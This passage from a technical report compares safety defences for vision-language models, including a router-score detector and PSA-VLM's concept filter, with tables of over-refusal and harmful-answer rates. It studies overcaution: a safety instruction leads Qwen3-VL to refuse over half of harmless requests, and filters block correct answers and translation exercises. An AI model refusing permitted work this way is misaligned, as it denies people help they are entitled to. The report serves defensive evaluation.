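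*Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar design in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router scores many small sub-networks and sends each token to a few of them. A linear classifier uses the router's scores at the last token of the request to predict whether the request is unsafe. If it flags the request, the system gives a fixed refusal. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

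| Model and defence | Harmless HoliSafe requests refused | Safe image and text, dangerous together: harmful answers | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, none | 3.0% | 50.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, instruction to check the image | 56.5% | 7.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, detector | 5.5% | 2.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-VL, none | 3.0% | 97.0% | 43.0% |
| Kimi-VL, detector | 12.0% | 1.0% | 37.0% |

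MMMU is a general benchmark of university-level questions about images. The detector never changes an answer that it allows, so any drop in MMMU accuracy should come entirely from false alarms. It blocked 14% of Kimi-VL's correct answers, which is close to the 12% of harmless HoliSafe requests it refused. It blocked about 3.5% of Qwen3-VL's correct answers.

The safety instruction is another example of how misleading a general benchmark can be. When Qwen3-VL was instructed to judge the safety of the image, its MMMU score rose by 6.5 points, even though it refused more than half of the harmless HoliSafe requests.

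Yang and colleagues trained and tested the detector on examples from HoliSafe, so false alarms may be more common elsewhere. They also report that it stopped every attack on two other benchmarks, but those contain only harmful requests, so a detector that refused everything would have had the same result.

### Which costs come from the concepts

False alarms are a problem for safety filters in general. The router-based detector has no readable concepts and still refuses harmless requests, and VLGuard causes over-refusal without a separate filter. Extra training can also change ordinary answers, whether or not a model predicts concepts. Most of PSA-VLM's measured loss on MME is an example of these general problems, since nearly all of it came from warnings on harmless images and disappeared when the team loosened the filter.

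Because PSA-VLM's language model also receives the original image features, its ordinary answers avoid the accuracy loss of a strict concept bottleneck. However, its choice of concepts can still interfere with ordinary tasks. "Illegal risk" covers pornography, jailbreaks and CAPTCHAs, and the classifier also applied it to translation exercises. An operator who relaxes the rule for that type to allow translation may also let through some of the other material, and the general benchmarks can't measure this loss of protection. Separate concepts for "printed text", "computer code" and "nudity" would allow a narrower exception.

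Separating these effects would require testing a version of PSA-VLM with the same modules and training data but only two outputs, "safe" and "unsafe", and a single general warning. If that version refused just as many harmless images, the named types would not be adding to those refusals. They might even help in use, because they give an operator a label to explain a refusal, such as the refusal to translate the words for a delicious dinner, and the two-output version would not.
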